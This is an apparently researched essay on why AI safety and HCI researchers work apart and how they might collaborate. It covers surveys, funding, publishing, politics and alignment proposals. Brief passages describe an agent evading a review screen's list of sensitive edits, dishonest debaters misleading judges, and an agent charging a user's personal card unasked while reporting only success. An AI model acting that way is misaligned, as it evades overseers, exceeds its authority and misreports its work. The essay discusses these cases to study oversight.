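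Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores on 272 papers. Their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62 but made the check less independent. These errors matter little for the main figure, because more than 90% of papers would still be disengaged even if the model had missed as many engaged papers as it found.

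The errors matter more for comparisons among the 163 other papers. Those comparisons suggest that the two sides engage differently. Radical confrontation was more common among ethics papers (26, against 6 safety papers), while critical bridging was more common among safety papers (38, against 21 ethics papers). Much of the direct engagement was about whose values an AI system should follow. None of the bridging papers covered robustness to attack, a common subject in safety research.

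The two fields' papers overlap more in topic than their few references to each other suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both AI safety and AI ethics researchers study ways to improve human-AI interaction. Safety researchers often treat it as interaction among several agents, some of whom happen to be human, whereas ethics researchers write more openly about harm to the people involved. The two groups could therefore study the same kind of problem and have little reason to search for each other's terms.

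### What the missing conferences could change

Both publication studies include FAccT, but neither includes CHI or CSCW. They measure the divide between safety and ethics, and FAccT is a poor substitute for HCI as a whole because many HCI researchers never submit to it.

HCI could be further from AI safety than AI ethics is. AI ethics researchers argue with safety researchers about extinction and regulation, while someone who studies how nurses use a scheduling system may never have had a reason to. But HCI could also be closer, because researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have studied overreliance and emotional dependence with methods that CHI reviewers would recognise. Researchers can also study whether people check an AI's answer without having to argue about longtermism.

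To measure the distance directly, researchers could count how often CHI and CSCW papers about AI cite work on alignment or oversight, how often safety papers cite them, and how many people publish in both places. They would need to include safety preprints and forum posts, and compare the results with HCI's links to another neighbouring field, such as software engineering. They would also have to decide what "safety" means. Shalaleh Rismani, one of the researchers behind the survey discussed below, led a CHI 2023 paper on applying safety engineering to machine learning. She also contributed, with several others, to "What is safety?", a 2024 CSCW piece about different approaches to digital risks and harms. A keyword search would find both, though neither title suggests a connection to the people who worry about catastrophe.

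Four differences could keep HCI and safety researchers apart: their preferred methods, the money and time they have, where they publish, and their politics. The kind of evidence differs for each.

### Preferences about method

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them about human-participant research. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two fields together, and found others through social media and searches for influential papers. Anyone who considered their work relevant to safe or ethical AI could take part. The respondents were 32 technical researchers, 26 "sociotechnical" researchers (a category that included HCI, psychology and empirical work on fairness), 25 who worked on governance and 10 who worked on philosophy or ethics. Most were academics, more than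 90% worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry.

Everyone read about four risks: programmers losing their skills because they rely on AI, small languages disappearing, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, they rated the usefulness of several research methods from 1 to 5. Some methods involved studying or consulting people, while others, such as building an automated benchmark, did not. For serious current risks, the sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average than the others. The technical researchers also preferred the methods involving people, but by 0.32 points less, or about 0.42 points.

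The preference for human methods was also 0.33 points smaller for future risks than for current ones. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers would rate the two kinds of method about equally for a serious future risk. But the preference was 0.38 points larger for serious risks than for less serious ones, so concern about very large harms doesn't seem to make people lose interest in human research. They may find it hard to imagine what a study of today's users could reveal about a system that doesn't exist yet.

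The survey gave respondents few ideas to rate. Its only future risks were lost languages and human extinction. For extinction, the options that involved people were working with expert red-teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems. The survey didn't include an experiment on whether human reviewers can catch sabotage, which respondents might have found more useful. The result is decent evidence of how these 93 people judged a short list of methods, but it doesn't show that they would reject the programmer experiment.

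Some interviewees who valued human research still had doubts about it. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that existing randomised trials of human-AI interaction were badly designed and poorly controlled. Others questioned how researchers measure trust, or pointed out that companies update models too often for anyone to test every version on people. These are doubts about particular studies, and HCI reviewers raise them too.

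The disagreement was sharper over qualitative research, such as interviews and observation. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher replied, in effect, that a careful interviewer can learn a great deal from ten people, but that the field's obsession with scale makes this hard to explain. Several interviewees preferred uplift studies like the biology trial, which produce an average effect that can be listed beside a benchmark score. In the programmer experiment, these readers might accept a count of missed errors but not interviews about why the programmers missed them, although a designer could need those interviews to learn how to improve the screen.

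Technical researchers also reported collaborating less with other disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. This is the survey's most direct evidence of a gap between people who build and test models and people who study users, though it relies on respondents' own estimates and groups HCI with several other fields.

### Time and money

Bo and colleagues asked people to rate how severely various barriers had limited their human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The average ratings were as follows.

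| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of access to participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to run human studies | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing datasets | 1.3 |
| Preference for leaving such studies to other disciplines | 1.3 |
| Doubts about whether the method fits the research goal | 1.3 |
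| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 |
| Difficulty with ethics requirements | 1.0 |
| Concerns about publication | 1.0 |
| Concerns about career | 0.9 |

Lack of time and funding ranked well above doubts about the methods as reasons for not doing human studies. This counts against the idea that safety researchers avoid human studies only because their culture looks down on such work. People in every discipline also said they would do more human research than they currently did.

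One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another abandoned a study of human-AI interaction, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. The programmer experiment would fall between the two. If each of the 120 programmers spent two hours on it at $75 an hour, paying them would cost $18,000, not counting the work of building the two screens and obtaining ethical approval. Researchers also have to find suitable programmers and exclude impostors. One interviewee needed several rounds of recruitment because scammers kept signing up.

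Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers gave higher ratings than sociotechnical researchers to uncertainty about how to run human studies (1.9 against 0.87), preference for existing data (1.7 against 0.71) and difficulty with ethics requirements (1.6 against 0.67). The groups did not differ significantly on time or funding, so those can't explain why technical researchers do less human research. Both groups averaged 1.1 on doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust. If these answers are accurate, technical researchers mostly lack training and experience, which a good HCI collaborator could supply.

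Still, a lack of time partly reflects priorities. A researcher who has no time for a nine-month study of programmers may have spent those nine months on three benchmarks. One interviewee described a colleague who was running large human studies and longed to go back to a benchmark, which takes a few months "and then it's done". People may also find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit they think a colleague's methods are weak.

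The sample probably makes the two fields look closer than they are. People who attend a conference on "safe and ethical" AI have already shown some interest in both safety and ethics, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more favorable to human-AI interaction research than most. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research, acknowledge that they may have missed its strongest critics.

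Funders influence which studies researchers can afford. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the AI safety community grew in 2022 with money from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed when his exchange FTX went bankrupt, but the community kept growing. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who led that study, said that some of the fund's grants had paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and that the professors regarded the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

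This suggests that money can draw researchers into a subject before they accept its philosophy. Something similar happened with interpretability. Naomi Saphra, who works on it at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics had taken up one branch of the field because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

The same incentive could bring HCI researchers into AI safety, but some funding programmes don't invite them. Bo and colleagues say that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project are aimed mainly at technical work, and argue that describing a scheme in technical terms discourages people from proposing human studies. However, an interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders become more open to sociotechnical projects. Who paid for what is well documented, but there is much less evidence of what researchers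 would have done without the money. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would help separate the effect of funding from that of researchers' existing interests.

### Prestige and "human-washing"

The low ratings for career and publication concerns suggest that most participants did not see prestige as a major obstacle, though it clearly was for a few. One woman in a highly theoretical group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided human studies because her peers would think she was doing "'woman' research". A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks and AGI planned to work human questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Others had supervisors who opposed working with human participants or institutions that did not value it.

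An average can hide problems like these. If nine people rate career concerns at 0 and one rates them at 4, the average is only 0.4, but that one person may leave the subject. People who have already left would also be missing from the survey. The interviews are good evidence that some researchers face this pressure, but they don't show how many.

Raising the status of human research risks what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", which means including human participants superficially to create an appearance of validity. In the programmer experiment, a team would be human-washing if it asked ten students with no code review experience whether they trusted the agent, then described the agent's new screen as "validated with humans". The students' answers wouldn't show whether professional programmers catch a missing permission check, and the description could persuade a company to rely on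 the screen.

Human-washing would become more likely if conferences required human participants without finding reviewers who could judge the studies. Bo and colleagues therefore recommend that technical researchers learn enough about neighbouring fields to recognise good work, but they don't ask every safety researcher to run human studies. They also recommend that students have supervisors from more than one discipline and that funders allow for the higher cost of studying people. These measures fit their survey results fairly well, since technical researchers reported more uncertainty than hostility.

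### Where researchers share their work

AI safety researchers can learn, argue and gain recognition outside universities. Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold the community together: building membership through online forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, doing research, and running prize competitions. A student who joined through the forums or careers advice could follow the community's research for years without reading a CHI paper.

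Differences in publishing habits may also partly reflect disagreement about how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it within two years has little reason to spend eight months waiting between a CHI deadline and the conference. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that such a person might feel "We can't be standing around writing." The same belief discourages long human studies, because a three-year experiment on whether reviewers become complacent would, on this view, finish after the results were most needed. A researcher who expects slower progress would find both the conference and the long study worthwhile.

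The forums have their own barriers to entry. To join the Alignment Forum, a person has to win the trust of existing members, which Transformer reports they can do by posting plenty of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in AI alignment is not enough, and a professor with 30 CHI papers on overreliance might still have to start by posting there. CHI similarly requires papers to be placed in the context of the HCI literature, which an alignment researcher may find just as tiresome.

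Separate publishing can lead people to repeat each other's work. Some language-processing researchers complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and so kept rediscovering existing methods. Bo and colleagues make a similar complaint about uplift studies. They say the people who run these trials worry about whether laboratory tasks are realistic, but rarely use the years of HCI and social science research on that problem. This is one of the few claims specifically about the distance between safety and HCI. It would be easy to test by counting citations in the uplift studies, but Bo and colleagues don't give a count.

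Interviewees blamed both communities. A philosopher said it was hard to find experts in human-centred AI and connect them with people who wanted their help. A sociotechnical researcher thought HCI and social science researchers should approach the safety community instead of waiting for an invitation. One technical researcher suspected that some people in AI safety were prejudiced against university research because they believed much of the good work had come from outside universities.

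Anyone can observe these publishing habits, so they are better documented than prestige or political hostility. Their effect on what researchers read is less certain. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out the forums. As a result, neither study could detect a LessWrong discussion of a CHI paper, or a safety researcher who reads widely in HCI but cites little of it.

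### Politics

Some people keep their distance because they think the other community's priorities are wrong or its influence harmful. The distraction and scoping arguments described earlier are fairly mild forms of this disagreement. A more hostile version came in 2024 from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on AI safety and is now one of its fiercest critics. They argue that a "TESCREAL bundle" of ideas explains why companies want to build AGI. The acronym stands for seven overlapping beliefs and movements, including transhumanism (which favours using technology to enhance human beings), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

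In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They contend that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harming marginalised groups. In Hendrix's interview, Torres said AI safety and the leading AI companies grew out of the same movement. On this account, HCI researchers who relabelled their work as AI safety would lend respectability to the people causing the harm.

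Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label usefully points out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to determine much of the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humanity or settle other planets. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over whether AI might kill everyone within 30 years. If it might, it makes sense to worry about it, and if it won't, other problems deserve the attention.

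The reply is persuasive about individuals' motives. The history of a movement doesn't show why a particular person studies whether programmers miss errors, and the results would be the same whoever paid for the research. But Brennan goes too far in saying that philosophy hardly enters into the dispute. Two people could agree that the chance of extinction is 1% and still disagree about how much to spend on reducing it, because one gives great weight to future generations and the other gives priority to people suffering now. The reply also doesn't settle whether companies misuse the word "safety". Transformer, whose main funder also supports much AI safety research, accuses them of "safety-washing", which means warning about catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first.

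Critics of AI safety have had trouble publishing too. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the journal issue that contained both the Gebru and Torres paper and the study by Ahmed and colleagues. They told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged authors from writing about power or had found their papers too negative. Contributors to the special issue helped review one another's work, which allowed the papers to be published but exposed them to less scrutiny from people who disagreed with them. The same problem arises when safety researchers comment on each other's forum posts.

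It is hard to tell how many HCI researchers feel this hostility, so politics is the least well measured of the four differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found radical confrontation in fewer than 1% of papers, but people who dislike a field may ignore it, and reviewers may remove the angriest passages. Saphra told Transformer that academics had felt the kind of suspicion they would have towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Bo and colleagues did not ask detailed questions about participants' politics. Some of their interviewees thought the two fields had similar goals, though others complained that attempts to bring them together at IASEAI had been superficial, and one said that the safety groups had "money and presence".

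A researcher who accepted everything Gebru and Torres say could still run the programmer experiment. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their alternative to AGI as building well-scoped systems, which have a defined purpose that researchers can test. An agent that edits an online shop's billing code, with a programmer who must approve each change, comes close to that description. The researcher might turn down AI safety funding and leave "AI safety" out of the paper's title, and still produce the figures that a safety researcher needs.

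## Whether alignment is already part of human-centred computing

Some HCI researchers see no need to argue that their work belongs in AI safety, because they think alignment, one of the central topics in AI safety, was already part of their field. Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan makes this case in *HCC Is All You Need*, a very short paper that places HCI within the wider field of human-centred computing. If he is right, some research on human-AI interaction is already alignment research, even if it isn't called that.

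### Gilbert's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment aims to bring a complex technology into line with what people want it to do.
2. Human-centred computing has had this aim for over 40 years and has made progress on it.
3. Alignment is therefore a type of human-centred computing.

Gilbert supports the second premise by listing questions that the field has worked on: who exactly the people are, how to find out what they want, how stable those wants are, whether people can help design the technology, and how to tell whether it is good for them. Researchers who train a model on people's preferences face the same questions, and he would rather they used the existing answers than reinvented them under new names. He suggests that the word "alignment" may be unnecessary.

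He also gives the argument as an equation, which he says he included "to observe norms":

{(*AI*, *L*) : *L* ∈ 𝓛, *AI* ∈ argmin ∫ *L*(*AI*′, *h*) d*h*} ⊂ HCC

Here *h* is something people want, and the loss *L* measures how badly an AI system serves that want. The integral adds up the losses over everything people want, and "argmin" selects the system with the lowest total. The symbol ⊂ means that all of this is part of human-centred computing (HCC).

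The equation is partly a joke, but it helps show where the argument is weak. Most of the questions on Gilbert's list concern *h* and *L*, meaning whose wants count and how to recognise a failure. The equation assumes that somebody can build the system with the lowest loss. Much technical alignment research is about how to build such a system, and how to tell whether one that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere.

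The conclusion also needs the premise that work belongs to a field if it shares the field's aim. Error-correcting codes help computers do what people want by keeping a stored file intact when part of a disk fails, but few people would call them human-centred computing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini might accept the premise, because they define AI safety research by its aim, but they also allow one piece of work to belong to several fields. On their view, alignment could be part of human-centred computing and still be AI safety research.

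### What the "sensible" kind leaves out

Gilbert limits his claim to the "arguably more sensible kind" of alignment, which tries to make AI systems respect human intentions and values. His examples are learning what users want and building models that can explain themselves. He contrasts this work with the "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters" among whom the term "alignment" first became prominent. He doesn't say exactly which research he is leaving out, but it presumably includes work on future systems that might seek power or escape human control.

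This line is hard to draw by topic. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, one of the papers he cites as sensible, is a 2018 agenda about finding methods that would still work on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also co-wrote this agenda. A company could use the same methods to improve a chatbot. "Sensible" therefore seems to describe a researcher's motives or forecasts better than it describes a set of problems.

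The restriction makes the conclusion easier to defend but less interesting to the AI safety community. Many of its members worry most about a system that resists correction, and the argument may not apply to that case.

### A system with goals of its own

The main objection to Gilbert's view appears in the comments on a 2024 blog post about alignment and HCI by computer scientist Jessica Hullman. A commenter imagined a powerful AI system that nobody fully understands. Some part of it has a goal that conflicts with human goals, and the system is clever enough to manipulate people to achieve it. The commenter couldn't see how better interface design would solve this and thought it was mostly a technical problem for machine learning.

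In the programmer experiment, an agent trying to access customers' invoices could learn which edits the new screen lists, then open the same gap through a file the list doesn't cover. A longer list would make this harder, but it wouldn't change the agent's goal.

Review can also become less reliable when an agent is not trying to deceive anyone. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, for a total of 83. Developers then train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts until the obvious errors disappear. Reviewers now catch only two of the remaining ten. Fewer errors get through (8 instead of 17), but developers who still assumed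 that reviewers caught 83% of errors would trust them far too much. The training might also teach the agent to make new subtle errors.

The reply to the objection is that somebody still has to notice such behaviour, judge it and act on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point about AI control, which tries to keep even a misaligned system from doing serious damage, for example by having other AI systems monitor it. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the institute expects that a person will eventually have to confirm any costly action prompted by an automatic filter. That person may be reading unfamiliar code and may struggle to stay alert after a long run of harmless changes. The institute wants trials with human auditors to find out which procedures work, and the programmer experiment is close to being such a trial.

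Interface design can also limit a system's opportunities to mislead. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, describe a research tool that writes spreadsheet code and then translates it into plain language by fixed rules. They value the translation because it helps people understand and edit the code, but it also prevents the model from leaving out an awkward line, as it could if it wrote the summary itself. The new review screen would have the same advantage if ordinary software compiled the list of sensitive edits directly from the changed lines.

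In the blog discussion, the commenter accepted that the interface is one of many places where an advanced system could fail critically, and that work on it could be very valuable. Hullman accepted that HCI won't solve many of the specific problems that machine-learning researchers call alignment. She objected only to treating HCI as the final layer of a product, because HCI researchers try to bring people's needs and values into every stage of design.

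These concessions support a weaker conclusion than Gilbert wanted. Alignment and human-centred computing overlap, but neither contains the other. If people must check and correct AI systems, then alignment needs research on people. But for alignment to be a type of human-centred computing, that field would also have to include the work of changing a system's goals, which can require methods that HCI researchers have no special knowledge of.

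### Hullman's middle position

Hullman thinks HCI can help a good deal with alignment, but mostly in ways that machine-learning researchers don't ask for. She compares the HCI researcher to a consulting statistician whose client wants a clever way to get an answer from a large, messy dataset. The statistician explains that the question requires different data.

Machine-learning researchers do have narrower questions about people. When they train a model on raters' choices between pairs of outputs, they often fit a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each output a single score *u* and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))). They also have to decide how to word the question and how many comparisons one person can make before getting careless. Hullman suspects that psychophysics, the study of how people perceive and compare stimuli, has more to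 offer here than HCI, and thinks machine-learning researchers could probably work much of it out themselves.

HCI's larger contribution would be to question the objective. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a cautious answer and 30% prefer a blunt one. The formula gives the cautious answer a score about 0.85 higher, whether every rater is undecided or two groups firmly disagree. A developer who looked only at the scores would train the model to be cautious with everyone. By Hullman's account, HCI researchers don't assume that everybody shares the same values. They would be more likely to ask who the 30% are and whether they need a different product. Hullman expects that taking this approach seriously would mean rethinking almost everything about models that people use directly.

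She sees little incentive for machine-learning researchers to do so, since the collaboration would be slow and messy and their own field is moving fast. She therefore thinks HCI researchers who want influence should be the ones to adapt, by learning machine learning well enough to make concrete suggestions and publishing where machine-learning researchers will read their work. Critch also wanted people to change fields, but he wanted AI researchers to move into human-robot interaction.

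One commenter disagreed about incentives, arguing that at least large companies in regulated industries have growing reasons to review the harms their models might cause. The commenter added that when these companies tell users to check a model's output, users soon ignore the advice. Hullman doubted that a provider could change this if users had no reason of their own to check.

Her advice is realistic about how academic fields work, but it means that the people best placed to notice a badly chosen objective must first spend years learning the methods of those who chose it. In doing so, they may come to share the same assumptions. The survey by Bo and colleagues also suggests that technical researchers would welcome some help, since many were unsure how to run human studies.

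### Four proposals for joint work

The earliest of four detailed proposals was *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), by researchers at OpenAI. They wanted to test a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would train the systems to win, in the hope that the best way to win is to tell the truth. Whether it is depends on the judge. A good judge could follow arguments that no person would have thought of, but the systems would learn to exploit a judge's biases.

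AI systems in 2019 couldn't debate well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters too. They described this as a variant of HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly plays a machine, but without the secrecy. In one informal trial about theoretical computer science, even the layperson present at the debate believed the liar. This person had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater hadn't noticed. In a second trial, a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. Two trials on different questions are weak evidence, but the second changed how the judge and debaters interacted, not what the debaters knew.

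Terry and colleagues, who worked mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, started from the person using an AI system and divided alignment into three parts: agreeing on what the system should do (specification), agreeing on how it should do it (process), and helping the user check and understand the result (evaluation). At the online shop, the agent could first state that tidying the billing code won't change who can open an invoice. The programmer could then forbid edits to certain files and use the list of sensitive edits to check the result. They deliberately gave little attention to AI safety and deceptive AI, and their focus on the user's own goals leaves out the shop's customers.

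*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers from HCI, language processing and machine learning. It argued that alignment has two directions: aligning AI to humans, and aligning humans to AI, which it defined as helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. The paper listed scalable oversight and existential risk among alignment's challenges, though it described existential risk as something that "some" researchers hypothesise. The difficulty with the second direction is that people can adapt badly, as when a programmer learns to approve an agent's changes at a glance.

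A fourth proposal, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, grew out of conversations between people with different views of AI risk, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Krueger and Kirk-Giannini were among the contributors. The agenda contains 15 proposals, on subjects from legal liability to political polarisation. The one closest to HCI is to test whether interpretability methods help people predict what a model will do, steer it, and anticipate deception or manipulation. This partly answers the objection about hidden goals, because a tool that exposes such a goal does not protect anyone if its users misread the display.

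| Proposal | What HCI would contribute | Who would set the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and Askell | A technique for replacing AI systems with people in experiments | Alignment researchers, with social scientists helping to design the experiments |
| Terry and colleagues | Concepts and designs for stating a goal, controlling the work and checking the result | HCI researchers, on behalf of users |
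| Shen and colleagues | Ways to learn people's values, and studies of how people understand and adapt to AI | Both fields, with HCI leading on how people change |
| Curtis and colleagues | Tests of interpretability with people, and interaction designs that improve supervision | Mainly safety and ethics researchers, though tests with people would help decide which methods work |

Terry and colleagues give HCI the most freedom in their proposal, and they also write the least about catastrophe. Irving and Askell deal directly with systems that may outperform their supervisors, but they borrow one technique from HCI and don't list HCI among the fields they want to recruit from. They would welcome evidence that debate fails, but an HCI researcher who joined them would start with debate and have less chance to ask Hullman's kind of question, whether people should supervise the system in some other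 way. Curtis and colleagues offer a useful compromise, because whoever defines success has some control over a field's direction.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The bidirectional approach has attracted the most visible HCI activity. In 2025 its supporters ran a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and a meeting at CHI. The workshop received more than 100 submissions, and the meeting filled its room with over 100 people. NeurIPS accepted a later version of *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025) as a position paper. Hullman had recommended roughly this kind of publishing and organising at machine-learning conferences.

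*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) then proposed a three-hour workshop for CHI 2026 in Barcelona. It said that HCI's voice had been "notably absent" from the growing number of alignment workshops. The organisers included Lama Ahmad of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who was also due to give a keynote, and employees of Google DeepMind. The four themes were human values, interfaces, evaluation, and how people and AI change together. None was specifically about AI systems that hide their aims. The attendance figures show considerable interest among HCI researchers, but not whether anyone changed how they train or test a model.

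At another meeting, in September 2025, 70 people from 43 institutions discussed teams of people and AI systems. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers sought participants interested in systems that stay safe when something fails, which is closer to the concerns of safety researchers.

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, extended the three-part scheme of Terry and colleagues to AI agents that people use for months. They added adaptation (what an agent should carry forward from earlier tasks) and recalibration (how people update their trust). They count a change in people as an improvement only if their expectations come to match what the agent can actually do, which avoids the difficulty with "aligning humans to AI". In one of their examples, an agent completes its task but exceeds its authority. A user asks it to book a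 flight to a conference, but the company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card without asking and reports only that the flight is booked.

Long and Chilton, like Gilbert, say that HCI researchers have studied closely related problems for decades, but they draw a different lesson. They keep the word "alignment", call model training necessary, and want to translate HCI's ideas into the language of alignment researchers. Their view is easier to defend than Gilbert's, though their paper is a position statement and doesn't test whether the translation helps.

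Irving and Askell's proposal has had more influence on alignment research itself. In 2020, OpenAI's experiments with people showed that a dishonest debater could win with ambiguous language, or with a long argument whose flaw was very hard to find. In 2025, theorists responded with a new form of debate, which UK AISI now wants researchers to test on people. The institute credits Irving and Askell with inspiring many of the questions in its agenda. By early 2026, its Alignment Project had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* mentions mathematics, economics and cognitive science among the fields represented, but not HCI.

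*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for Gilbert's complaint that alignment researchers overlook existing work. It points out that HCI researchers have widely studied people's tendency to trust machines and to favour evidence for what they already believe, but that scalable oversight researchers have rarely investigated either. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers judged a language model's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. All could check the answers online, and half also received research guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong.

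Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study in which people who talked to a model beat both the model and people working alone. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers to a four-option test, and the model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. This strategy would score 79%, compared with 70% for the model alone and about 48% for the person alone, guessing when unsure. But the person catches none of the model's errors on unfamiliar questions, and the advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

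Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, has complained that later oversight experiments were too small or otherwise too weak to detect the hard-to-find flaws, and he wants more debate experiments with people. He has also looked for ways to depend less on human accuracy. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes forms of debate that would still work if the judge were wrong about a small fraction of questions. A commenter asked how anyone could measure that fraction on questions whose answers nobody knows. Experimenters can measure it on questions with known answers and see how quickly it rises with difficulty, but they would still have to extrapolate to the cases that matter most.

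In 2026 Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team helped found Resolution, which intends to automate much of its alignment research. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* presents automation as a way to make progress fast enough. Automation would also give people something new to check, because AI agents would be writing the arguments that other AI systems are safe.
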